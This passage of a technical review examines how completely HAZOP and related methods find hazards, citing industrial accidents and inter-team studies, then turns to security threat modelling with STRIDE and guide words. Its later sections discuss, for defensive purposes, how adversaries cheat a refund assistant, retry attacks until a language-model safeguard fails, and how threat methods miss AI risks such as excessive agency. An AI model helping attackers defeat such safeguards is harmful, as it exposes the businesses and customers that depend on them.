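If teams disagree mainly about minor hazards, they could find the hazards that account for most of the expected loss even if they find only a small share of all hazards. The best support for this comes from ASSURANCE, a European exercise from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant using a mixture of HAZOP, what-if questions, checklists and diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. The teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important events.

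The exercise was an easy test in some respects. The teams visited the site together and shared the answers to their questions, and they were looking for accidents large enough to cause damage beyond the plant's boundary, such as a burst ammonia tank, which are hard to overlook. Lauridsen and colleagues warn against extending the finding to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in their ability to identify hazards and the measures that would prevent them.

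ASSURANCE also shows why almost nobody measures completeness by expected loss. Six of the teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The highest estimate for a rupture or disconnection of the arm connecting a road tanker to the plant was more than 10,000 times the lowest. The teams agreed fairly well on which accidents were most and least likely, but calculating expected loss requires the actual probabilities. With estimates this far apart, the same list of hazards could score high or low depending on which team's estimates were used.

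Estimates of severity also vary. Caseley and colleagues compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Of the 35 hazards on both lists, the contractors gave 23 the same severity. They differed by one grade on seven and by two grades on three. On the remaining two, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Some of these differences were legitimate. For example, one design used more toxic materials.

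### Estimating what both teams missed

Analysts can also use the overlap between two lists of hazards to estimate how many hazards both lists missed. This technique, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

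For hazards, let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers that two teams find, and N₁₂ the number that both find. The second team found a share N₁₂/N₁ of the first team's hazards. If the teams worked independently, and every hazard was equally easy to find, the second team should have found about the same share of all the hazards. So N₂/N = N₁₂/N₁, which gives

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

If two teams each find 100 hazards and 80 of the hazards are on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 80 = 125. Each team has found 80% of that total. Together they have found 120, which leaves about five that neither has found.

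These numbers match one reading of the Process Improvement Institute's 80%, but the consultancy doesn't define "overlap". It could mean that each team found 80% of the other's hazards, as in the example, or that 80% of all the hazards found were on both teams' lists. In the second case, two teams with 100 hazards each would share about 89, the estimated total would be about 112, and each team would have found 89% of that total.

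A bigger problem is that some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a plant has 200 hazards, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any of the 100 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 100 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 90 + 10 = 100 hazards, with 81 + 1 = 82 in common. The formula gives a total of 122, so each team appears to have found 82% of the hazards when it has found half. Similar training and checklists also lower the estimated total, because the teams tend to find and miss the same hazards. High agreement between teams is therefore weak evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

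Caseley and colleagues applied the formula to the hazard lists of the two defence contractors, who had used HAZOP together with checklists and experience of similar projects. Two independent auditors each compared the lists, the second without seeing the first's results.

| | Midway through the project | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
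| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Share found by each contractor | 49% to 67% | 85% to 88% |

Caseley and colleagues think the rise in the last row may reflect a maturing analysis. But the estimated total also fell by about 20 hazards, which is odd if it measures a property of the equipment. The auditors' judgement may partly explain this, since someone has to decide which entries on two lists describe the same hazard. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other had listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. The contractors had also designed different equipment to meet the same requirement, so some hazards may have existed in only one design. One contractor also simply missed excessive vibration, and the other missed inadequate ventilation.

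A hospital study found much less agreement. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) examined a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two matched groups of five staff worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. One used SWIFT, a relative of HAZOP in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions about each step. The other used HFMEA, which lists the ways each step can fail and rates their likelihood and severity. Like HAZOP, both methods rely on a team going through a system step by step with prompts.

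The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the HFMEA group found 72 in six hours. Of the SWIFT group's risks, 17 had a full match on the HFMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. The serious risks did not match any better. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks that needed further analysis, and none of those 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list.

Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and used a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers:

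N = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) / (N₁₂ + 1) − 1

This gave a total of 190 risks, so the SWIFT group had found about 32% and the HFMEA group about 38%. The total falls to about 150 if partial matches count as full matches and rises to nearly 260 if they don't count at all. The same facilitators ran both sessions, which could have made the two lists more alike.

Potts and colleagues also compared both lists with what the service already knew from investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and board meetings. These had identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the service takes blood samples. The HFMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the structure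 of the exercise. The task diagram covered only the work under the service's direct control, so both groups had little reason to look beyond it. Capture-recapture cannot correct for this, because the estimate of 190 leaves out hazards that neither method could find.

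## Which kinds of hazard does HAZOP miss, and why?

Suokas and Pyy's study of 69 incidents came closer to showing which hazards an analysis misses than a completeness score, which doesn't identify them. They looked for the contributors to each incident (the faults, errors and conditions that helped to cause it) and judged which of these an analyst would have identified by applying four methods to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP, action error analysis, failure mode and effect analysis (which lists the ways each component can fail) and MORT (a branching checklist of management oversights).

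They judged that the methods would have identified 55% of the contributors, a validity of 0.55. The figure was 66% for physical contributors, 49% for human ones, and 33% for management and information ones. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the process state were the hardest to identify.

These figures pool the four methods, so none of them measures HAZOP alone. Action error analysis concentrates on human error and MORT on management, so HAZOP alone may well have done worse in both areas. The analyses were also hypothetical. Suokas and Pyy already knew what had gone wrong when they decided what a team would have noticed, so they could easily have overestimated it. The ranking is more believable than the percentages, and it agrees with other accounts. Pasman and Rogers write in *HAZOP* that engineers recognised early on that the method represents human error and organisational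 failure poorly.

### Hazards outside the model

A HAZOP can be complete only within its model of the plant. In the version Taylor and colleagues used on the methanol plant, the model consists of volumes that hold material and energy, flows between them, and substances with known properties. It can therefore miss hazards that involve a volume, flow, form of energy or substance property the model omits.

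Taylor and colleagues found examples of each. Their worksheets did not account for height, although liquid at the top of a vertical pipe can run back down, and the HAZOP missed that methanol could escape backwards through a pump. They overlooked that pipes can store liquid as vessels do. Some components, such as drain valves, were not on the drawings.

Even a careful HAZOP team can miss hazards that depend on the plant's layout. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, explains that a HAZOP usually takes place before anyone has made three-dimensional models of the plant, so the team cannot assess where things will be in relation to each other. A standard process drawing shows that a pump connects to a tank, but not that the pump will sit directly above another machine and drip on it.

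The HAZOP team can supply some of the information that the drawing lacks. Pasman and Rogers report that Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers there when HAZOP began, was impressed by early attempts to automate it but warned that a serious hazard may depend on a condition that nobody can read from the drawing and that one team member happens to know about. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, who surveyed ten offshore operators in the early 1990s for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, defended HAZOPs of existing installations on similar grounds, since the team already knows the layout and has learned from experience which equipment tends to block.

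Substances can also behave unexpectedly. At the methanol plant, the thick residue left after distillation formed a scum, so operators could at first fill a waste drum only a quarter full and had to return to it later. Taylor and colleagues found this hard to explain even afterwards. A team can use the guide word OTHER THAN to ask whether the wrong substance is in the vessel, but they can't learn from any guide word how the right one will behave.

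Laboratory tests can close part of this gap. For an earlier design that included a reactor, questions from the analysis led the team to test the reaction, and the test showed that the pressure after a failure could be higher than they had thought. But engineers periodically discover new ways for equipment to fail, and *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003) points out that no team can consider a type of failure before somebody has discovered it.

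### Start-up, shutdown and maintenance

Teams usually write the design intent for normal operation, so the guide words produce departures from it. During start-up or cleaning, people open valves that are usually shut, switch off protective devices and stand close to the equipment.

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, has repeatedly criticised companies for leaving these activities out. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017) collects its findings. ("Process hazard analysis" is the term in US regulations for HAZOP and similar studies.) In 2010 a heat exchanger burst at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and killed seven people. Workers had to clean the exchangers periodically, and the exchangers routinely leaked when restarted. The refinery's 1996 analysis did not cover this work. The 2006 update classed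 start-up as non-routine but recorded the existing procedures as adequate. No one had examined what would happen if workers departed from those procedures.

An explosion killed a worker at an Ashland Oil site in Kentucky in the early 1990s while operators were relighting a heater after a two-week shutdown. Fuel gas had collected inside the heater before they lit the pilot. State inspectors found the same gap in the company's hazard analysis, which covered only normal operation.

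Errors are also more likely at these times. Tew and Bridges put the chance of a mistake in following a procedure at more than 1 in 100, and say it can reach 1 in 10 per task when workers are tired, out of practice or in a hurry to restart. If a start-up has 20 tasks and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) at a rate of 1 in 100, and 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) at 1 in 10.

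Practice was also uneven among the offshore operators surveyed. Some examined start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately, while others included them in the study of normal operation. Rushton and colleagues considered some of the companies' procedures deficient in this respect.

Going through the operating procedure step by step deals with much of the problem but can still miss interruptions. The action error analysis at the methanol plant had not covered stopping mid-step and restarting. If operators stopped the plant while it was distilling under vacuum, the pressure inside rose. When they restarted it, the steam jacket could heat the liquid faster than the pump restored the vacuum, which sent overheated vapour into the condenser. Taylor and colleagues added "stop", "restart" and "shutdown" to their questions for each step.

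### Misdiagnosis and management

HAZOP can miss accidents that happen because an operator misreads the situation. The operator may carry out every action correctly and still cause an accident, because the actions suit a different situation. A HAZOP team applies guide words to flows, temperatures and steps. The operator's belief about the plant is not normally one of the attributes the team examines, so nothing prompts them to ask how it could be wrong.

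Final checks and start-up at the methanol plant revealed several opportunities for such mistakes. One temperature sensor worked only while liquid flowed past it. When the plant stopped, it measured the temperature of the heating cable on the pipe instead. The controller's display showed only one alarm when two were active, and it was unreadable in direct sunlight. Several engineers also inspected a valve that was installed back to front and passed it because it looked correct.

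A team could record "operator misreads temperature" as the cause of a deviation and still know little about when the misreading will happen or what the operator will do next. Suokas and Pyy recommend separate, more detailed analyses of important human activities, and say diagnosis needs new methods.

Management failures are harder still to attach to a node. Poor training and staff shortages can affect every valve in the plant, but they don't appear on any drawing. The lead operator at Ashland had two very inexperienced helpers, and the crew had bypassed safety shutdown features. A HAZOP team might list those features as safeguards without asking who would be on shift or whether the crew routinely switched them off. After a fatal accident in 2008 at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, the Board asked the company to examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards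 in every scenario it analysed.

Suokas and Pyy expected analysts to mention management and information problems mainly in general terms rather than in terms specific to the incident. For example, "inadequate training" is true of many accidents, but a plant manager couldn't learn from it that two novices should not light the heater.

### Combinations of failures

Many studies deliberately exclude combinations of failures. Taylor and colleagues' main criterion was that no single equipment failure or operating error should release liquid, overpressurise a vessel or cause a similar extreme event. They considered two failures together only where they judged failure especially likely. In the action error analysis, they generally did not consider what would happen if an operator made a mistake and the interlock also failed, unless the result would be immediately dangerous.

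Time is one reason for such a rule. A plant with *n* possible failures has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. For 200 failures that is 19,900 pairs, which would take a team more than 330 hours to review at one minute each. There are more than 1.3 million combinations of three.

The other reason is that a combination of failures can seem too improbable to pursue. Suppose two alarms are each out of order 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are out of order 0.01% of the time, and a team might reasonably move on. But if a tenth of each alarm's downtime comes from a shared power supply, both are out of order 0.1% of the time for that reason alone, and about 0.11% of the time once coincidental failures are included. This is eleven times the first estimate. The consultancy Primatech's list of common deficiencies includes failing to consider causes that could disable both a plant's control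 system and its safety system.

Baybutt, who worked at Primatech, gives a stronger reason to distrust the single-failure rule. Engineers usually design plants so that a major fire or explosion requires several failures. Teams find scenarios with more events harder to imagine and are quicker to dismiss them as not credible. The rule can therefore exclude some of the worst accidents from the discussion. It also depends on failures being accidental, so it offers little assurance if someone causes them deliberately.

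Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, describe teams that still dismiss severe scenarios as "double jeopardy" because they assume several independent failures would have to coincide. Miller and Lakhani reply that catastrophes have rarely come from a single initiating event. They recommend assuming that the bad outcome happens and asking how anyone would detect and limit it. For example, a team that cannot say why a compressor would vibrate until it leaked can still recommend a vibration sensor and a gas detector.

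### Hazards that cross nodes

HAZOP divides a plant into nodes, which makes it harder to find accidents that have causes in more than one node. Repetition between the analyses of neighbouring nodes helps when a disturbance travels from one node to the next, but it helps less when two conditions look harmless in their own nodes and are dangerous only together.

In 2014, a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four people at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The release involved a connection of this kind. Valves joined the liquid feed line to a waste-gas vent at three points, and at the time of the accident one valve was fully open and another slightly open. To find this hazard, a team that studied the feed line and the vent as separate nodes would need to ask, while studying one of them, what would happen if somebody connected the two. The Board said that DuPont's analyses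 had not effectively identified hazards from non-routine operations such as opening these valves, so the case also belongs under the earlier heading.

HAZOP can also miss hazards outside the boundary of the study. At the methanol plant, the HAZOP team missed the need for a vacuum breaker (a device that lets air in before suction can crush a tank) on a storage tank outside that boundary. The analysts doing the action error analysis found it only because they followed the consequences further than their instructions required. Baybutt suggests adding a "global" node that covers the whole process, but says that this is no guarantee.

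### When everything works as intended

If the design intent itself is unsafe, the plant can cause harm without deviating from it, and HAZOP misses the hazard because its guide words only describe deviations. If the shop from the earlier example had designed its refund assistant to pay £50 to anyone who complained, a customer could collect money every day while the assistant did what the shop intended.

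The charging pump at the methanol plant was set to start and stop at the same liquid level. Every part worked as specified, but as the tank filled, waves on the surface repeatedly crossed that level and switched the pump on and off, which can wear out seals and release flammable liquid. Setting slightly different levels for starting and stopping solved the problem.

In another case, the programmers had allowed only actions that they knew to be safe, so operators could change the position of a drain valve at just one step in the process. At other steps, they could not send leaking methanol to a drain, even though they might need to.

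Pasman and Rogers discuss the same problem on a larger scale, where parts that all function correctly interact harmfully. This problem is one of the main reasons for STPA, which starts from unacceptable losses. Within HAZOP, Taylor and colleagues recommend writing down the purpose of each vessel, control device and operating step, so that a team can ask whether the design serves that purpose.

Feltoe would settle such questions in a design review before the HAZOP begins. Reviewers check whether the design will work, while a HAZOP team assumes that it will and looks for ways it could fail. Feltoe doubts that people can do both at once. Separating the two is sensible, but a flaw in the design intent may go unnoticed if the company skips the design review, which Feltoe says is common.

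### Hazards that teams find and set aside

Some accidents come from hazards that the HAZOP team identified but judged not to be serious. The methanol team realised that the product could freeze and block the condenser. They weren't concerned, because the cooling water should normally be warmer than the product's freezing point and a safety disc would burst if pressure built up. But the water was sometimes colder than expected, and the condenser blocked more often than they had predicted. The team had also just solved a different blockage nearby, which distracted them from this one.

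A qualitative study rarely supplies the numbers needed for such a judgement. Miller and Lakhani complain that teams write "potential overpressurization" without saying by how much. A vessel may only bulge at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure, although repeated episodes can weaken it, but it will almost certainly burst at 3.5 times that pressure.

Experience can make the judgement worse. Baybutt describes operators who have seen the temperature exceed its limit many times without harm and come to accept it, until it causes a runaway reaction. Even if the team takes the hazard seriously, managers must agree to act and somebody must finish the work in time. At the methanol plant, an ambiguous action sheet left the valve on the boiling vessel unsafe until the final checks.

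### The method or the study?

Taylor and colleagues divide omissions into those caused by poor application and those the method systematically excludes. People disagree about which matters more. Kaszniak (2009), who worked at the Chemical Safety Board, drew on its investigations in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* and blamed "continued misapplication" for hazards that companies failed to detect or appreciate. Baybutt, writing with lawsuits in mind, argued that an unforeseen accident does not prove negligence, since even a good team will fail to foresee some.

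Both had professional reasons for their positions. An accident investigator sees the studies that failed, and a consultant who performs such studies has an interest in avoiding liability for them. But Baybutt's later criticism went further than defending consultants required. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* summarises a 2015 critique that attributes many weaknesses to HAZOP itself, including the difficulty of identifying every aspect of design intent, the lack of guidance on finding the causes of a deviation, and a structure that gives a false sense of security.

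One way to separate the two kinds of omission is to ask whether a competent team with enough time, but the same information and rules, would have found the hazard. Such a team should have found it at Anacortes, where the exchanger failed because of high-temperature hydrogen attack, a form of steel damage that engineers already knew about. The 1996 analysis listed general safeguards against it without checking that they worked, and later updates left that analysis unchanged. The 2010 analysis did not identify the damage as a hazard for the shell of the exchanger that burst. Separate corrosion reviews also missed it, partly because they relied mainly on design figures rather than measurements from the running plant.

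Overlooking start-up is also a fault of the study, since HAZOP has a version for procedures. Even a better team would not have foreseen the scum in the waste drums, and it could not have checked the layout of pipes that nobody had drawn yet. A team can relax the single-failure rule to examine the most likely pairs of failures, but it cannot examine every combination.

Apart from a missing design review, the most common cause of a poor HAZOP study in Feltoe's experience is too little time. Another is a designer who answers each deviation with reasons why it can't happen, so nobody records it. Rushton and colleagues add that some guide words are so broad that the result depends critically on how skilfully the leader and team interpret them.

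### Would a better study find nearly everything?

Practitioners who defend HAZOP say these faults can be fixed. Tew and Bridges, of the Process Improvement Institute, argue that teams can find "the great majority" of accident scenarios in non-routine operation by applying guide words to each step of a procedure. The full version has seven or eight guide words, but they find that a version with two normally works best, in which the team considers what happens if the worker skips the step or performs it wrongly. They accept that the short version has weaknesses but say an experienced leader can compensate for them. They estimate that most existing analyses address less than 10% of the hazards of start-up, shutdown and maintenance during operation, so the potential gain is large.

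The Danish results support them on this point, because going through the operating steps raised the running total from 35% to 99% of the hazards identifiable from the diagrams. The Board's cases also show that ordinary studies neglect non-routine work. But neither those cases nor the consultancy's experience of thousands of analyses can show how much a thorough study would still miss, because the worksheets don't include scenarios that no team thought of.

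Suokas and Pyy, however, expected their four methods to identify only about half of the human contributors, even assuming that analysts had applied the methods to the whole plant. One of the four was action error analysis, which also examines each step. This is compatible with Tew and Bridges's result because they counted scenarios, and a team could foresee an explosion but miss one of the five things that contributed to it. But an engineer who doesn't know about that contributor may choose a safeguard that it disables.

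The practitioners are therefore probably right about skipped and badly performed steps, which cause many accidents. Their remedy helps much less with unknown chemistry, misdiagnosis, combinations of failures or an unsafe intent. Tew and Bridges themselves recommend a separate check for corrosion and other damage at every node. The eighth guide word, MISSING, is meant to catch procedures that leave out a necessary step, and it became an option only in the early 1990s.

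| Class of hazard | Why a HAZOP team misses it | Example | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the drawings | Guide words apply only to what the model contains | Methanol runs back down a pipe and out through a pump | Review the layout once it exists, and inspect the finished plant |
| Unknown property of a substance or material | No guide word supplies missing chemistry | Residue forms a scum in the waste drums | Test reactions, and check each node for known kinds of damage |
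| Start-up, shutdown and maintenance | The design intent describes normal running | Workers restart leaking heat exchangers at Anacortes | Apply guide words to each step, including stops and restarts |
| Misdiagnosis | The operator's belief is not an attribute of a node | A sensor measures a heating cable instead of the product | Analyse important human tasks separately; methods for diagnosis remain weak |
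| Management failure | It affects many nodes and appears on no drawing | Two novices help to relight a heater | Use a checklist of human factors, and review staffing and bypassed safeguards |
| Combination of failures | A single-failure rule excludes it, or the team thinks it incredible | A shared power supply disables two alarms | Examine likely pairs and shared causes, and work back from severe outcomes |
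| Interaction between nodes | Each condition looks harmless in its own node | Open valves join a liquid line to a gas vent at La Porte | Add a node for the whole process, and follow effects past the boundary |
| Unsafe design intent | Nothing deviates | Waves switch a correctly working pump on and off | Hold a design review first, and record the purpose of each part |
| Found, then set aside | The team lacks numbers, trusts past luck or leaves an action unclear | The team expects the condenser to block only rarely | Record the reasons, check them against operating data and re-analyse each fix |

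## Can guide words find deliberate attacks?

A HAZOP team normally looks for accidental causes, such as a failed pump or a forgotten step. If someone stopped the pump on purpose, the deviation would still be NO flow, so the guide words can still lead the team to it. But the team has to reassess how much the deviation matters, because most reasons for setting a hazard aside assume that nobody wants it to happen.

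### Choosing, repeating and combining

In *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), Gutfraind and Bier propose ways to manage the risks of systems built on language models. They consider it impractical to calculate expected loss for such systems, particularly against adversaries who adapt.

Suppose there are three ways to cheat the shop's refund assistant, worth £50, £45 and £10. If each loss happened by accident once a month, blocking the first would save the shop £50 a month. But a dishonest customer who cheats once a month will choose the £50 method and switch to the £45 method when the shop blocks it, so the shop will save only £5 a month.

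Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that affects one conversation in 1,000, someone who holds 1,000 conversations with the assistant has a 63% chance of causing it at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal should have a higher chance.

Deliberate attacks also make combinations of failures more plausible. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will rarely fail together by accident. But if an attacker can keep trying the first safeguard until it fails, and it then stays defeated, the attacker needs only about 100 attempts for each safeguard, or 200 in total. The single-failure rule is therefore unsafe for deliberate attacks.

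### Reusing a plant's HAZOP

A plant's worksheets already list harmful deviations with their causes and safeguards. A security reviewer can ask which of these deviations an intruder in the plant's computer network could cause. In the imaginary reactor, an intruder might be able to stop the cooling water and silence the high-temperature alarm. If so, the plant needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the network, such as a mechanical relief valve.

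Biernath, Dürrwang and colleagues (2022), in *Methodology for a combined Safety and Security Analysis based on Classic HAZOPs*, start from HAZOPs because chemical plants increasingly have network connections through which an attack could affect safety. Attackers can also target the safeguards. In *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, StJohn-Green and Wetherill point to the first reported cyberattack on an industrial safety system and argue that networked technology makes existing safety analyses inadequate. They add that detailed procedures for combining safety and security work are not yet mature.

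A review of this kind has the same gaps as the original HAZOP. The team may have left out an accident because it required three failures at once, but an intruder might be able to cause all three. The worksheets also contain little about theft of information, because someone can steal a secret recipe without changing any flow or temperature.

### Adding security attributes

Winther, Johnsen and Gran (2001), in *Security Assessments of Safety Critical Systems Using HAZOPs*, dealt with this by adding words for deliberate action and attributes such as confidentiality. For the shop, a team might take the order database as the component and confidentiality as the attribute. It would state the deviation (someone outside the shop learns a customer's address) and then ask who could cause it deliberately, and how.

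The prompt covers theft, but it already names the harm, like a heading in a taxonomy. In *Writing Effective Security Abuse Cases*, Srivatanakul, Clark and Polack (2004) thought that these guide words were too restricted to bring out most of an analyst's creativity. They went back to the general guide words and applied them to use cases, which describe a system's services and which Guiochet later used for robots.

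The analyst first writes down each actor's intent, capability and access to the service (the "association"), along with the conditions and steps of the service itself. The analyst then applies guide words to each of these and asks whether the resulting deviation could violate a security requirement. After identifying the possible causes, the consequences and the assets at risk, the analyst groups similar deviations and recommends remedies.

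| Part of the use case | Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's intent | OTHER THAN | The actor uses a service for a purpose its designers did not intend |
| Actor's intent | MORE | The actor repeats an action, or does it several times at once |
| Actor's capability | MORE | The actor can do more than the designers assumed |
| Association | AS WELL AS | Someone else can use the service too |
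| Condition | PART OF | The system checks only some of the things it should |
| Sequence of steps | LESS | A step drops out |

Ordinary HAZOP misses harm that occurs when everything works as designed. The first row helps because it covers deviations by the person using the system. Srivatanakul and colleagues give the example of an actor who obeys every security rule but uses an innocent-looking exchange to pass on secret information. OTHER THAN covers an enormous number of improper purposes, so the analyst still has to think of the specific one.

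### From a deviation to an attacker's goal

Srivatanakul and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary web shop where customers could browse the catalogue, register, order and change a password. The registration service rejected anyone who had already registered. When the team applied the guide word OTHER THAN to the customer's details, they realised that the shop would treat two spellings of one name as two customers. One person could then take a one-per-customer offer several times. Small changes to a street name would get around a one-per-household limit in the same way.

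The worksheet entry contains most of a test objective. The customer who varies the details becomes the actor, and the consequence becomes the outcome. A tester only has to add a success criterion: *a customer gets the web shop to grant a one-per-customer offer more than once; the attempt succeeds if the shop honours the offer on a second order from the same person.*

The objective is broader than the deviation that suggested it because it leaves out the altered spelling, which is an attack method. It also leaves out the deviation's probability. A safety analyst might reasonably ignore the few customers who misspell their own names by accident, but the objective concerns someone who does it for gain.

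Srivatanakul and colleagues found the work tedious and the results repetitive. They also noticed that they had missed cleaners, who may have physical access to terminals and servers, because the use cases listed only customers and an operator. They had overlooked the network too, where someone could intercept or forge messages, because phrases such as "the system presents to the customer" didn't mention it. Their study shows that guide words can produce attackers' goals, but not what share of those goals a team would find, because the three researchers did the analysis themselves and had no reference list of threats.

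### STRIDE

Measurements exist for STRIDE, a method closely related to guide words. Microsoft has had documented methods of threat modelling since 1999, according to *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008), and STRIDE is the best known of them. Its name comes from the initials of six categories of threat. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system and pairs each element with the categories that apply to it. Elements can be external entities (such as users), processes, data stores or data flows.

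| Category | Meaning | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another user or program | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or software without permission | Data flows, data stores, processes |
| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | Data flows, data stores, processes |
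| Denial of service | Someone makes a resource unavailable to its users | Data flows, data stores, processes |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that they should not have | Processes |

A diagram with *E* external entities, *F* data flows, *S* data stores and *P* processes therefore gives

candidate pairs = 2*E* + 3*F* + 3*S* + 6*P*

One user, seven flows, one store and two processes give 2 + 21 + 3 + 12 = 38 pairs. For each pair, the analyst uses a threat tree (a branching checklist of more specific threats) to decide which threats apply.

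The procedure resembles a HAZOP, but its six categories are a short list of types of security breach. They stay the same whether a process pays refunds or sorts photographs, whereas a HAZOP team derives its deviations from what each part is meant to do. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, criticises STRIDE's categories for leaving out who the actor is and whether the action was authorised. This omission is serious for misuse, because a dishonest customer is entitled to use the refund assistant and to ask it for money.

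### How many threats do STRIDE teams find?

The first measurements came from Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Over two years, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed an online newspaper publishing system that had no security controls yet. The students had about 50 pages of documentation, lectures on STRIDE and its catalogue of threat trees. Teams spent an average of 25 hours on the task. Two experts marked the reports independently. They disagreed on less than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed, and settled those cases by discussion.

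On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (its precision, or discrimination in the HAZOP studies), and the team found 36% of the existing threats (its recall, or completeness by number). One team found 8 of 60 threats and another found 53 of 55. Teams that spent more time did not find more correct threats. In a third year, four teams analysed a version with controls on who could log in and what they could do. Average precision fell slightly to 76%, and recall to 31%.

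The 36% measures how thoroughly the students applied STRIDE, so it isn't comparable to the 35% for the HAZOP at the methanol plant. The experts' reference list consisted of the applicable items in STRIDE's own threat trees, which the students also had. On average, the teams overlooked nearly two thirds of the threats on a checklist they had been given. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the students. The experts also accepted a threat as correct only if it clearly related to an item in the trees, so a real threat that STRIDE's makers had never thought of would have counted as a mistake. The students presumably found a smaller share of all possible attacks.

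Some evidence also suggested that the prompts help. Before using STRIDE, all four third-year teams neglected authentication (checking who a user is) in their security requirements, despite explicit instructions to cover it. Afterwards they covered it in some detail, including how the site should prove its identity to customers. However, by then they had also spent longer on the system.

Scandariato and colleagues call their work a descriptive study because it didn't compare STRIDE with anything. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) reports a later controlled experiment, in which 110 students worked in teams to analyze a home monitoring system. Half the teams examined each element separately, while the others examined interactions between elements. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the comparison in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022)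 with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs and had about half as much time.

| Study | Variant | Teams | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | Elements | 10 | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | Elements | 4 | 76% | 31% |
| *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* | Elements | 14 | 60% | 62% |
| *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* | Interactions | 13 | 60% | 49% |
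| Mbaka and Tuma | Elements | 12 | 40% | Not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Interactions | 10 | 43% | Not measured |

In the 2018 experiment, a researcher drew up a separate reference list for each team's diagram, so its recall isn't directly comparable with the earlier 36%. Comparing its two groups is more informative. The teams that examined interactions found a smaller share of the threats, even though this approach should reveal attacks that involve more than one component. Their more complicated instructions may be the reason. One pair in the replication reported 70 threats, of which 7 were correct. Some teams had listed categories without describing how the threats could occur.

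All these participants were students. Professionals might do better, but the one industrial comparison here, *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), didn't report recall in its summary of results. It compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that considers risk first, in two case studies. In a given time, participants found the same number of threats with either method, but twice as many high-priority ones with eSTRIDE.

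### Recent tests on systems that use AI

Software with deliberately planted flaws offers a better reference list, because the flaws certainly exist and don't come from the method under test. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used two such applications, with 70 known flaws between them, to check threat modeling results. Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool covered 39 of the 70 (56%). It missed all ten flaws in a bank's AI customer support and covered 39 of the other 60 (65%).

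The researchers' own tool, which combines a language model with STRIDE and several lists of AI-specific threats, covered 65 of the 70. They didn't count false positives, and for one application they merged the results of two runs. The tool's advantage could come from the model, the extra lists or both, so the result doesn't favour guide words over taxonomies. It does show that a systematic method can miss an entire part of a system if its prompts don't suit that part.

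Updating the categories for AI may not be enough. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed with AI in mind to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's top ten risks for language models, nine of which applied to the system. One method covered three of the nine and the other two covered four. None identified "excessive agency", or giving a model too much power to act, which would be an obvious concern for an assistant that can pay refunds. The study covers a single system, and because the comparison is with a fixed list, it can't reveal risks that both the methods and the list miss.

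Two further studies tested how well language models sort threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE's six categories, but not whether a method finds new threats. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) found that models often missed a threat's secondary categories. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) found that larger models did better, but not reliably enough.

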